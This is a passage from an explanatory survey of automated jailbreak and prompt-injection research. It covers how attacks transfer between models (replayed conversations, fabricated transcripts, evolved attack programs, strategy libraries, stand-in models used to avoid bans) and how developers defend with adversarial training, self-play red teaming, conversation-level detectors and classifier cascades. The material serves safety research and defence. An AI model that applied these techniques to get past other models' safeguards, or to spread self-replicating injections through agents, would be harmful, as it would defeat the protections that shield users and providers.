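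The attackers' skill still limited what they achieved after the model complied. Experts built effective tools for breaking into systems, while novices got poorly working programs they couldn't improve. One experienced bulk-mail operator with little programming knowledge had AI build an entire sending platform. The platform's email authentication failed throughout the logged period, and Gmail eventually began limiting its messages.

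## Whether generated attacks transfer to other models

An attacker who wants to avoid a provider's bans could develop an attack on an open-weight model and send only the finished version to the closed model. Developers would similarly like to test new models with attacks they already have. Both depend on transfer, which means that an attack succeeds on a model, goal or setting other than the one it was developed for.

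### What can transfer, and where

Suppose a reader has got one library's chatbot to reveal a novel's ending and wants to try the same on a second library's chatbot, which runs on a different model. The reader could reuse any of four things.

| What the reader reuses | In the library example | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The message that asked for the marking key | Nothing |
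| A recorded conversation | Every message to the first chatbot, in order | The second chatbot's replies |
| A strategy | The advice to pose as a teacher | The wording and the response to each refusal |
| A whole procedure | The attacker model, its instructions and its rules for retrying | Whatever the procedure adapts as it runs |

Suppose a reader uses an attacker model to jailbreak a library's chatbot with a question about a novel. The reader could then try the same attack on a second library's chatbot, which is a new target, or ask the first chatbot about another novel, which is a new goal. A friend could also try the strategy with a different attacker model. If the first library updates its chatbot, anyone reusing the attack there is testing it on a later version of the same target. An attack that transfers in one of these ways can fail in another.

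Research on transfer began by testing whether the exact text of an attack worked on other models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that token strings Zou and colleagues developed on two open models succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and the first Claude, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. Those target models date from 2023. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reports that later attempts had mixed results, particularly against models with heavy safety training.

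Studies also calculate transfer rates differently. Some count every attack sent to the new model. Others count only the attacks that had already worked on the old one, which usually gives a higher figure, because leaving out the failures also leaves out many of the hardest goals. Neither figure shows how much the attacker gained from the earlier work. If $S_B$ is the success rate on the new model $B$, the gain is

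$$S_B(\text{with reused material}) - S_B(\text{from scratch})$$

with the same attacker and the same number of prompts in both cases. Some models are so easy to jailbreak that almost anything works on them, so an attack can have a high transfer rate and no gain at all. Researchers often report only the first of these two rates.

### Replaying a conversation or running the attacker again

When an attacker replays a conversation, the messages stay the same but the new target writes its own replies:

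$$r'_t = M_B(q_t \mid H'_{t-1})$$

Here $q_t$ is the old message, while $H'_{t-1}$ contains replies that the attacker model had not seen when it wrote that message. Suppose the first library's chatbot mentioned a wedding in the last chapter, and the reader's next message asked who got married. If the second chatbot has talked only about the novel's themes, the same question doesn't follow from the conversation and makes the reader's aim obvious. An attacker model running live would have followed up on the themes, and it could have tried something else after a refusal. Replay sends the next recorded message regardless, so it is a harder test than letting the attacker adapt again.

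Feng and colleagues ran both tests with PsychJail. They trained four attackers, each against a different open model. They then ran each attacker live on the other three models and, separately, replayed its successful conversations on them.

| Model used in training | Success on that model | Attacker run live on the other three | Successful conversations replayed on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
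| Gemma 2 9B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 84.3% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.0% | 73.1% | 54.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 57.2% | 41.0% |

Replaying conversations did 16 to 23 points worse than running the attacker live, even though only successful conversations were replayed and the live attacker faced every goal. This is weak evidence about how well multi-turn conversations transfer, because most of PsychJail's successes came on the first turn, so most replays tested a single opening message. The live attacker could write a new opening and then follow up. Follow-ups had also helped on the original targets, so their absence from most replays could explain much of the gap.

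*SEMA* avoids the mismatch, since its attacker scripts the whole conversation in advance. On AdvBench, of the scripts that worked on the small model Qwen 2.5 3B, 85.1% also worked on Llama 3.1 8B and 92.6% on GPT-4.1 mini. On HarmBench, the figures were 78.0% and 88.6%. These rates count only scripts that had worked on Qwen. Over all the AdvBench scripts, *SEMA* reports success rates of 79.9% on Qwen and 83.3% on GPT-4.1 mini. If all three AdvBench figures describe the same scripts, those that had failed on Qwen must have worked on GPT-4.1 mini at a rate of

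$$\frac{0.833 - 0.799 \times 0.926}{1 - 0.799} \approx 0.46$$

A script's result on Qwen therefore helped predict whether it would succeed on GPT-4.1 mini, but sending every script without testing it on Qwen first would have lowered the success rate by only nine points. Neither target was completely new to the attacker, because Llama 3.1 8B was the target in training and GPT-4.1 mini had scored the replies.

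The same experiments included Crescendo and GOAT, which adapt to the target's responses. The researchers ran both attacks against GPT-4.1 mini and then reused the resulting prompts on other models. Of the GOAT conversations that worked on Qwen, 67.8% also worked on GPT-4.1 mini, the model they had been adapted to, but only 21.0% worked on Llama. For Crescendo, the figures were 78.6% and 55.1%. SEMA's drop between the same two models was much smaller. Replay may weaken responsive attacks more than scripted ones, but SEMA's training against Llama would produce the same pattern.

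An attacker can also fix both sides of the conversation, so that the new target receives a finished transcript and writes only the last reply. This prevents any mismatch, but the attacker needs access that accepts made-up earlier replies. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) evolved such transcripts against the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers then sent the 40 transcripts that earned the judge's top score of 5, unchanged, to five closed models.

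| New target | Replies scoring 4 or 5 | Replies scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

The second column of results is the like-for-like comparison, because every transcript had scored 5 on the original model, though the researchers emphasise the first column. On every new target, most of the attacks scored lower than they had originally. Part of the drop may come from the judge, which was again GPT-OSS-120B. If it had given some transcripts a 5 by mistake, their scores would tend to fall on any new model.

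Transfer between open models depended heavily on direction. Transcripts evolved on Qwen3 8B scored 4 or 5 on GPT-OSS-120B only 2% of the time, while transcripts evolved on GPT-OSS-120B did so on Qwen3 8B 70% of the time. Model size didn't fully explain the difference. For transcripts from Llama 3.1 70B, that rate was 92% on Qwen3 8B but only 8% on GPT-OSS-20B, though both are much smaller than Llama.

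### Whole procedures and RedDarwin

*RedDarwin*, from October 2026, tested how well whole attack procedures transfer. It turns 47 published attacks into programs. A coding agent then revises them, combines them and writes new ones, and the system keeps a program only if it improves on the attacks it is compared with. On the 50 goals and four target models used in development, revision raised the average success rate of the 47 attacks from 18.8% to 47.3%. Many published attacks evidently do poorly against newer models without revision but still contain useful ideas.

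The researchers then froze the programs and ran a selection of them on 50 new goals, using the four development models and three models that had played no part in development. They chose the selection by development results alone, taking the five best originals and 11 evolved attacks. *RedDarwin* reports results for each attack, which give these averages:

| Goals and target models | Original attacks | Evolved attacks |
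|---|---|---|
| Development goals, development models | 50.2% | 91.8% |
| New goals, development models | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| New goals, new models | 37.5% | 64.6% |

The evolved attacks lost about seven points on the new goals and another 20 on the new models. The originals lost 11 points on the new goals and hardly any more on the new models. Evolution had therefore partly fitted the attacks to the four development models, although they still clearly outperformed the originals on the new models. Both groups probably also lost some points because the researchers had picked the top performers, some of which will have scored well in development by luck.

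The evolved attacks beat the originals on two of the three new models, by 34 points on GLM-5.3 Flash and by 48 points on MiniMax M3. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, the evolved attacks averaged 45.5% and the originals 46.0%.

Individual attacks varied even more. One evolved attack's success rate fell from 96.5% in development to 12% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another's rose from 78% to 84%, the highest rate of any selected attack on that model. It had ranked tenth of the 11 in development, so an attacker who kept only the top performers would have discarded it.

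In a further test, a coding agent could choose among all the attacks and adapt them to the target's replies, using up to ten prompts per goal. It succeeded on 80% of goals against Gemini 3.8 Flash, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 100% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Sol result is the weakest evidence of transfer, because the related GPT-5.6 Luna was one of the development models and the two may share weaknesses. On Gemini, the agent did far better than the average fixed attack but no better than the best one. Much of its advantage may have come from choosing an attack that suited the target, though the study did not limit the fixed attacks to ten prompts.

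### Choosing a model to practise on

The PsychJail attackers that did best on their own training target did worst on other models. *TROJail* (2025), which also trains an attacker for conversations, found a similar pattern. Its attackers averaged 82% to 85% success on other targets when trained against two fairly resistant models, and 56% to 73% when trained against easier ones.

Part of this pattern arises because the averages leave out each attacker's own training target. The average for the PsychJail attacker trained on Gemma therefore includes the easy Mistral model, while the average for the one trained on Mistral includes both hard models. On Llama and Qwen, the two test models they shared, the attacker trained on Gemma averaged about 80% and the one trained on Mistral about 65%. This gap of about 15 points is smaller than the 27-point gap in the full averages, but still large.

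Feng and colleagues attribute the gap to the tactics each attacker learned. Storytelling and logical argument worked on all four models. Tactics based on commitment or relationships accounted for 7.8% of the successes against Mistral and at most 2.5% against any other model, so an attacker trained on Mistral learned tactics that were of little use elsewhere. This can only be a small part of the explanation, because losing all of those successes would lower the success rate by only about eight points. Attackers may also learn less from an easy target, because when nearly every attempt succeeds, training has few failures to compare with the successes and rewards a sloppy attack almost as much as a good one.

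Training an attacker on several models at once may help its attacks transfer. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained attackers on one target or on two together, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Training on both substantially improved transfer to other model families. This fits Park and colleagues' earlier finding that attackers trained only on Llama 3.1 8B did poorly on GPT-OSS-20B.

An attacker can also use a stand-in model to find out which existing attacks to use. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that starts with 70 known single-turn jailbreaks and learns which ones to favour. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown odds. JailbreakSkill's ranking formula is one solution to it. The transfer tests used another, an algorithm called EXP3, which picks each jailbreak at random according to a set of probabilities.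 When a jailbreak works, EXP3 raises its probability, and raises it more if the jailbreak was an unlikely pick.

The attacker learned its probabilities on about 9,000 practice requests and then applied them to 1,239 others. When the attacker uses a stand-in model, the real target receives only the final requests.

The attack transferred well between closely related models. When its probabilities were learned on Gemma 3 12B, it succeeded against Gemma 3 27B 87% of the time, two points less than when they were learned on the 27B model itself. Learning them on the 4B model gave 82%. Probabilities learned on Llama 3.3 70B, which is from a different company, gave 83% to 91% on four Gemma models. Not all of this success came from the learned probabilities. Across the 15 models in the study, the test requests succeeded 44% of the time with no jailbreak and 73% with one popular jailbreak.

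The same popular jailbreak succeeded only 6% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, whereas an attacker that had practised on that model, using another bandit algorithm, reached 49%. Preferences learned on a more typical model could therefore mislead an attacker targeting GPT-OSS-20B. In a small trial, Shukla and colleagues also used probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B to attack the commercial model Grok and succeeded 21% of the time. They treat that figure as preliminary because the rate varied with the model's settings and even the time of day, and because filters around such a model may block attacks that the model itself would not resist.

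Changing the kind of goal affected success less than changing the target model. When the attacker practised on requests from five subject areas and then attacked the sixth, average success rates differed from the standard test by no more than about six percentage points. In *RedDarwin*, too, the evolved attacks lost much less effectiveness on new goals than on new models.

### Giving a strategy library to another attacker

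A strategy library is text, so one attacker model can use a library from another. The clearest measurement of whether this helps is for prompt injection attacks that plant instructions in material, such as a web page, that the target model reads while working for someone else.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, built PIMiner, a system that starts with an empty library and adds strategies as it runs. It filled the library by attacking agents that ran on four different models, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the attacker. The researchers then gave the library to PAIR and tested it with other attacker models against GPT-4o mini, which was not one of the four. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker, the library raised the success rate from 0.14 to 0.52.

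Unlike most transfer studies, this one compared the same attacker with and without the library. The test was small, with successes rising from three to 11 out of 21 cases. Wang and colleagues chose to highlight Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they report that the library also helped the other attacker models they tried. A prompt injection has to fit the user's innocent task as well as the attacker's goal, so it is uncertain whether a jailbreak library would transfer equally well.

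PIMiner's library also did not work on every new target. With the original attacker and ten attempts per case, it succeeded in 76.2% of a set of 21 cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61.9% against GPT-5.1. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded in one of the 21 cases and in one of 30 cases in a second set.

*RedDarwin* reports a comparable jailbreak test with 20 goals, ten prompts per goal and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target. An agent running on Kimi K3 succeeded on 25% of goals without a library, 50% with the published attacks and 75% with the evolved ones added. An agent running on Grok 4.6 went from 30% without a library to 50% with the full one. Kimi K3 had also evolved the attacks, which may have made them easier for it to use. The agents could equally have differed in general skill, and their gains differed by only six of the 20 goals.

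### Why attacks transfer

Developers train their models on overlapping internet text and use similar methods of safety training, so their models may have the same gaps. Xu and colleagues reviewed jailbreak robustness and found that the attacks with both high success and consistent results across models were mostly strategy-based or multi-turn. They note that safety training data consists mainly of short, single-turn exchanges, which would leave long conversations poorly covered in many models.

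The results of *ContextualJailbreak* fit this explanation. The two Claude models scored within three points of each other and far below the models from OpenAI and Google, as one would expect if each company's training methods mattered more than a model's size. But the companies keep most details of their training private, and none of these studies tested how changing the training data affects transfer.

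Some apparent transfer occurs because an attack strong enough to work on a resistant model will often work on a weaker one, whatever the two have in common. Xu and colleagues divided each attack's success rate on new models by its rate on the original ones, and the ratio was above 1 for several attacks, including PAIR. The new models were open ones with 3 to 27 billion parameters, while the originals included Claude 3.7. Similarly, when the attacker runs live, a target is easier to jailbreak if it is less capable than the attacker.

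Angell and colleagues looked for the link inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, it turns the text into lists of numbers, called its internal representation. Two models may represent the same prompts in similar ways, in which case a prompt that exploits a flaw in one might exploit a matching flaw in the other. To measure the similarity, the researchers fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each of 20 open models and recorded which 100 other prompts each model placed closest to each one. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in two models, their similarity is

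$$\frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

or the number of pairs that the models share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33.

The researchers then sent each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, ten times each. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's average score on one predicted whether it would work on the other. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer by this measure, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity can't be the only cause.

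Angell and colleagues found stronger evidence in an experiment with three pairs of models from different families. In each pair, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests, and mixed in the imitating model's own refusals so that it would not forget how to refuse. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model became more likely to work on the model it imitated, even though the imitating model had never been trained on the other's answers to harmful requests.

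This shows that making one model more like another can increase transfer. It doesn't isolate internal representations as the reason, because imitation also changes a model's style and which prompts work on it. It also doesn't rule out the first explanation, since models with the same training data probably end up with similar representations too. The study used only single-turn prompts, so it didn't test whether similarity also predicts the transfer of multi-turn attacks.

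Attacks may also transfer because all capable chatbots have learned to follow context. Staying in character, accepting a premise and building on earlier answers make a model more useful, but they also help an attacker. *ContextualJailbreak* reports another test, in which four open models received the same material in three forms. The final request alone earned the top score 9% of the time on average. Packing all the earlier material into the same message raised this to 29%, and presenting it as a dialogue with the earlier replies included raised it to 90%. The dialogue did best on every model.

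The advantage of dialogue is probably smaller than it looks, because the system evolved its attacks as dialogues, which put the other two forms at a disadvantage. When Ha and colleagues converted human-written conversations into single messages, many worked about as well as before. The ability to follow context also can't explain why some models resist. Claude Opus 4.7 can follow a long conversation, but it still refused 26 of the 40 transcripts outright. This ability may explain why many models can understand an attack, but whether they comply must depend on something else, most likely their safety training.

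### Testing conversations against strategies

It is still unknown whether conversations transfer to other models less well than the strategies behind them. PsychJail's comparison is the closest test, but its live attackers could respond to the new target, while its recorded conversations were fixed. Most of the successes also came too early for the conversation to matter.

A fairer experiment would begin with attacks that had needed at least three turns on the original model. It would then pursue the same goals on a new model in four ways:

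1. The attacker model starts from scratch.
2. The attacker model receives a description of the strategy that worked, but not the conversation.
3. The researchers replay the attacker's old messages, and the new target writes its own replies.
4. The researchers send the old transcript with both sides fixed.

Every version would need the same number of attempts and the same judge, preferably one not used to find the attacks. The difference between the first two versions' success rates would measure the strategy's contribution. If the second version also beat the third, a description would be more useful to an attacker than a recording. The fourth would show how much the recording's success rate drops when the replies no longer match.

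A live attacker could still do better only because it can react to refusals. The researchers could check for this by adding a version in which the attacker model gets the strategy but has to write all its messages in advance, as SEMA's attacker does. In the library chatbot example, they would compare a transcript from the first library with a new script by someone who knew only that posing as a teacher had worked.

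Feng and colleagues propose a different experiment to help explain the results. At matching points in a conversation, the researchers would choose the attacker's next tactic at random and have a separate model write the message. This would show which tactics work on which targets, regardless of which ones the attacker tends to choose. Repeating the experiment on more models would show whether the same tactics work widely enough to explain transfer.

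There is even less evidence on whether attacks transfer to later versions of the same model. A test would run the same attacks on each new release, with the settings and filters unchanged. *RedDarwin* shows that old attacks can be weak against new models and that revising them can restore some of their strength. But it doesn't test successive versions of any one model, so it can't show how long an attack keeps working, or whether the exact wording stops working before the strategy does.

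## How defenders use and answer automated attacks

A developer can run an attacker model on its own model before release, so it doesn't have to rely on attacks that transfer from other models. The library could have an attacker model spend a night trying to get the endings of a thousand novels out of its chatbot. It could then train the chatbot on better replies to the conversations that worked, and attack it again. The second round would need different novels and preferably different attacks, because a chatbot that had only memorised the first round would pass a repeat of it.

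Large developers already run automated attacks on their own models. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the company's automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI planned to continue automated red teaming after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest any reported jailbreak. This effort may be one reason Timm and colleagues' much smaller search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

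### Training on generated conversations

For *TRACE*, researchers ran five multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo, X-Teaming and ICON, and collected 4,000 conversations to train a defence. They split each conversation into several examples, ending at successive turns, so that the model could learn when to stop helping. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the examples, and the researchers replaced the target's reply with a refusal wherever the label called for one.

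They also added 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones on sensitive topics. Without these, a model could do well in training by refusing anything that sounded risky. Similarly, if the library's chatbot were trained only on attacks, it might refuse to discuss last chapters at all.

The trained model writes notes before every reply. It lists any signs of manipulation, such as a claim of authority or a gradual escalation, and then scores an innocent and a hostile interpretation of the whole conversation. If a library reader has asked who attends the wedding, who gives the speech and who is missing, the innocent interpretation might be that they are preparing for a book club, and the hostile one that they are trying to piece together the ending. The model combines its notes into a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers fully at 1 or 2, cautiously at 3 and not at all at 4 or 5.

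During attacks, the model's notes contained signs of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. In harmless conversations, the rate stayed near zero. Training reduced the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 74.9% to 14.5%. The model still fully answered 93.3% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 93.0% before training. The notes averaged 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 under attack, which adds cost and delay to every reply. Each successful attack took between 3 and 122 times as much effort as before, depending on the type of attack.

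### Why protection against one attack may not carry over

The same experiments included several older defences for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows success rates for three of the attacks and the share of sensitive but harmless requests that the model still answered in full.

| Defence | X-Teaming | ActorAttack | ICON | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 45.0% | 86.7% | 93.0% |
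| Red-Queen-Guard | 30.8% | 9.2% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| Neural Barrier Function | 85.8% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% |
| STAIR | 44.2% | 10.0% | 69.2% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 20.8% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 93.3% |

Red-Queen-Guard, a model trained on generated conversations in which the user claims to want to prevent harm, cut ActorAttack's success rate by about 80% but ICON's by only 8%. Training rewards a model for using whatever separates the attacks from the harmless conversations in its data. If all the attacks use similar cover stories, the model can learn to recognise those stories but not the harmful purpose behind them. For example, a library chatbot trained only on attackers posing as teachers could still trust one posing as a theatre director.

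TRACE may also have some of this weakness. Its training data included five of the seven test attacks, including all three in the table. The other two succeeded against TRACE 20.0% and 19.2% of the time, barely less than the 24.2% and 20.0% against STAIR, a defence that reasons about each prompt. These gaps amount to five goals and one goal out of the 120 tested per attack. When attacks are unfamiliar, TRACE's clearer advantage over STAIR is that it doesn't refuse nearly half of the harmless requests, as STAIR does.

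### Training attacker and defender together

A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date as the defender learns to resist them. Joint training addresses this by letting the attacker learn at the same time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. The model rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A classifier then checks whether the reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The attacker also wins if the defender refuses a harmless request, so refusing everything is a losing strategy.

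In its basic form, this is a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. With $\pi_A$ for the attacker's way of writing prompts, $\pi_D$ for the defender's way of replying and $r$ for the safety score of a prompt $y_A$ and reply $y_D$, the two sides pursue

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(y_A, y_D)\,\right]$$

Liu and colleagues prove that every reply is safe if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own approach. The defender scores zero for a refusal and less than zero for an unsafe reply. If some prompt still got an unsafe reply, the attacker would switch to it, and the defender would then do better by refusing. But the proof counts a reply as safe if the classifier rates it safe, and real training only approaches an equilibrium.

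Joint training helped most against the kind of attack it used. The game consists of single prompts, and for Qwen 2.5 7B, joint training cut PAIR's success rate from 30.5% to 18.5%, a relative drop of 39%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns, fell only from 88% to 80%.

Joint training reduced harmful replies more than training on fixed attacks did on one test, and about as much on another. On a set of disguised requests, Qwen 2.5 14B gave harmful replies 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after joint training. On a collection of handwritten jailbreaks, both kinds of training brought the rate down to between 10% and 11%. Joint training in its basic form took 44% to 48% longer, because the model had to write new attacks during training.

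Joint training also produced more varied attacks. When only the attacker learned, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, but under joint training no tactic made up more than 30%. Tava found a weaker benefit. Training the target as well delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. The two teams used different models, rewards and measures of variety, so the benefit may depend on details of the training.

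Wen, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAGIC* against using one model as both attacker and defender, because training it to attack pushes its weights in the opposite direction from training it to defend. They instead train two separate models in alternation, freezing one while the other learns. They also penalise the defender for refusing harmless requests.

### GPT-Red

The largest published example of joint training is GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI announced in July 2026 but has not released. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model from GPT-5.5 with about as much computation as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a new GPT-5 model. The model specialises in prompt injection, which can be direct, through the user's own message, as in an attack on the library chatbot's system prompt, or indirect, through material such as a web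 page.

In the indirect version, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as extracting private data from the system, and may change one piece of outside material. It can test drafts on the target before it submits a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules of the exercise. The target then earns its reward by finishing its task while ignoring the planted instructions, so it gains nothing by refusing to work.

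GPT-Red trained against many targets. In early experiments with only one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In another experiment with nine fixed targets, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the finished attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a prompt injection challenge against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of this lead came from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which lacked the attacker's special training, roughly matched the humans when it had to submit a single untested attack and did much better when it could query the target first.

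OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Resistance to attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and that it fails one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct injection test as the best model of four months earlier. When GPT-Red repeated the injection challenge against GPT-5.6, fewer than 4% of its attacks worked.

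These low rates come from tests against the attacker whose prompts had helped train the model. Wallace and colleagues also tested it on whole kinds of task, and on the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, that they had held back from training. GPT-5.6's average defence rate on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The tests were hard by design and contained some labelling errors, but they suggest that unfamiliar attacks remain a problem.

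GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, so the figures don't isolate GPT-Red's contribution. A smaller experiment is better evidence for the method. The researchers compared training a target against three attackers, one fixed, one fixed but able to test drafts, and one that kept learning. Training against the learning attacker improved the target fastest and made it the most robust to direct injections held back from training.

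GPT-Red's method is so far more promising for multi-turn jailbreaks than its results. Its training included some conversations that lead towards a forbidden request, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it was trained less on multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks than on injections. They plan to extend it to both.

Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that after the release GPT-Red found injections that spread like a computer worm, with agents copying them into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw this only in simulations and plans to train future models against it.

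### Reading the whole conversation

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate detector. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that such a detector needs the dialogue history as input, because attackers can split their intent across turns.

Conversation history can make a jailbreak detector more accurate. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares the same detector's results on recorded conversations when it reads each user message alone and when it reads all the user's messages so far. With the history, the detector missed 4.2% of the harmful conversations instead of 6.3%, and its false alarms on harmless ones fell from 51.2% to 22.0%. A question about who gives the wedding speech may look suspicious alone but ordinary after a long discussion of a novel's minor characters.

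A false alarm rate of more than a fifth of harmless conversations is still far too high for a public chatbot. The rate is high partly because a single flagged message caused the whole conversation to be flagged, so longer conversations had more chances of a false alarm. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 82 harmless conversations, in which case false alarms fell from 42 to 18.

Rereading a long conversation at every turn takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reduces this work by condensing each turn into a short numerical summary. A small network then processes the sequence of summaries and returns to the details of a turn only where necessary. On 14,038 conversations, the detector had an F1 score of 0.94, 0.07 higher than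 Claude Opus 4.7, and raised half as many false alarms.

The Neural Barrier Function, one of the defences in the table above, represents the dialogue as a point that moves with every turn. It learns a boundary around the safe region and intervenes when the point gets too close to that boundary. It nearly stopped ICON but hardly affected X-Teaming, which suggests that the learned boundary fits some attacks much better than others.

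*D-Judge* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites the target's replies so that their meaning stays the same but the judge no longer gives the attacker useful feedback. It lowered the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks to 8.6%. This kind of defence should be less effective against a person who reads the replies, or against an opening message that works immediately.

### What constant checking costs

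Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on running such detectors for a real service. Its Constitutional Classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on a written list of what the model may and may not help with. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

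The early classifiers checked prompts and replies separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. If a reader and the library chatbot agreed to call the heroine "the lighthouse", a filter that checked only the reply might not flag "the lighthouse marries the doctor". An exchange classifier would check that reply alongside the message that set up the code.

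This made the checks 50% more expensive, so the researchers added a cheaper classifier to screen everything first. If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of the traffic goes on to the second, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

If the first classifier uses one-third as much compute as the second and passes 10% of traffic on to it, the two together use about 43% of the compute needed to run the second on all traffic. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because each one leads to another check instead of a refusal.

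The final version replaces the first classifier with a probe, which reads the numbers that the protected model already computes as it writes. If $a_t$ stands for those numbers at token $t$, the probe calculates

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability of harm. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. The system averages the probe's output over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second check, which combines the scores of the probe and a larger classifier.

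| System | Cost compared with last generation | Serious weaknesses found per million test prompts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final version needs about 1% extra compute and has a refusal rate 87% lower than the early version's 0.38%. Compared with the last generation in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The reduction in compute is much larger and depends less on the choice of baseline.

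The improvement in security is less certain because serious weaknesses are rare. Testers found 13 in the previous generation with 695,000 prompts and one in the final version with 198,000. If the final version were no more secure, and discoveries were independent, testers would still have found at most one about 12% of the time. Further evidence of improvement is that testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,700 hours, whereas the previous generation had four.

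These refusal rates also depend on a narrow task. Anthropic's classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which most users never mention, and were tested on ordinary traffic. TRACE covers many kinds of harm, and its researchers tested it on harmless requests chosen to look dangerous, so its refusal rate of about 7% on those requests isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%.

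In Google's design, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe classifies the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a more expensive language model. Widening the uncertain range raises the cost because more cases go to the language model.

### Signals across an account

A detector that reads whole conversations can still miss an attack spread over several of them, like the split-up jobs in the criminals' logs that Cisco Talos analysed. A provider could look for such attacks by combining the detector's results from all of an account's conversations. This could also expose an automated attacker that starts a new conversation after each failure.

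A single flag is weak evidence that an account is being used for an attack. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless prompts, and its errors are independent, someone who sends a thousand harmless prompts has a 39% chance of at least one flag. The chance of five or more is about 0.02%, so repeated flags are much stronger evidence. But errors often aren't independent. A toxicologist might trigger the same false flag every day, as might a librarian who keeps asking the chatbot about last chapters to write a reading guide. A provider that bans accounts automatically would risk excluding legitimate users like these.

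### Whether to publish attack systems

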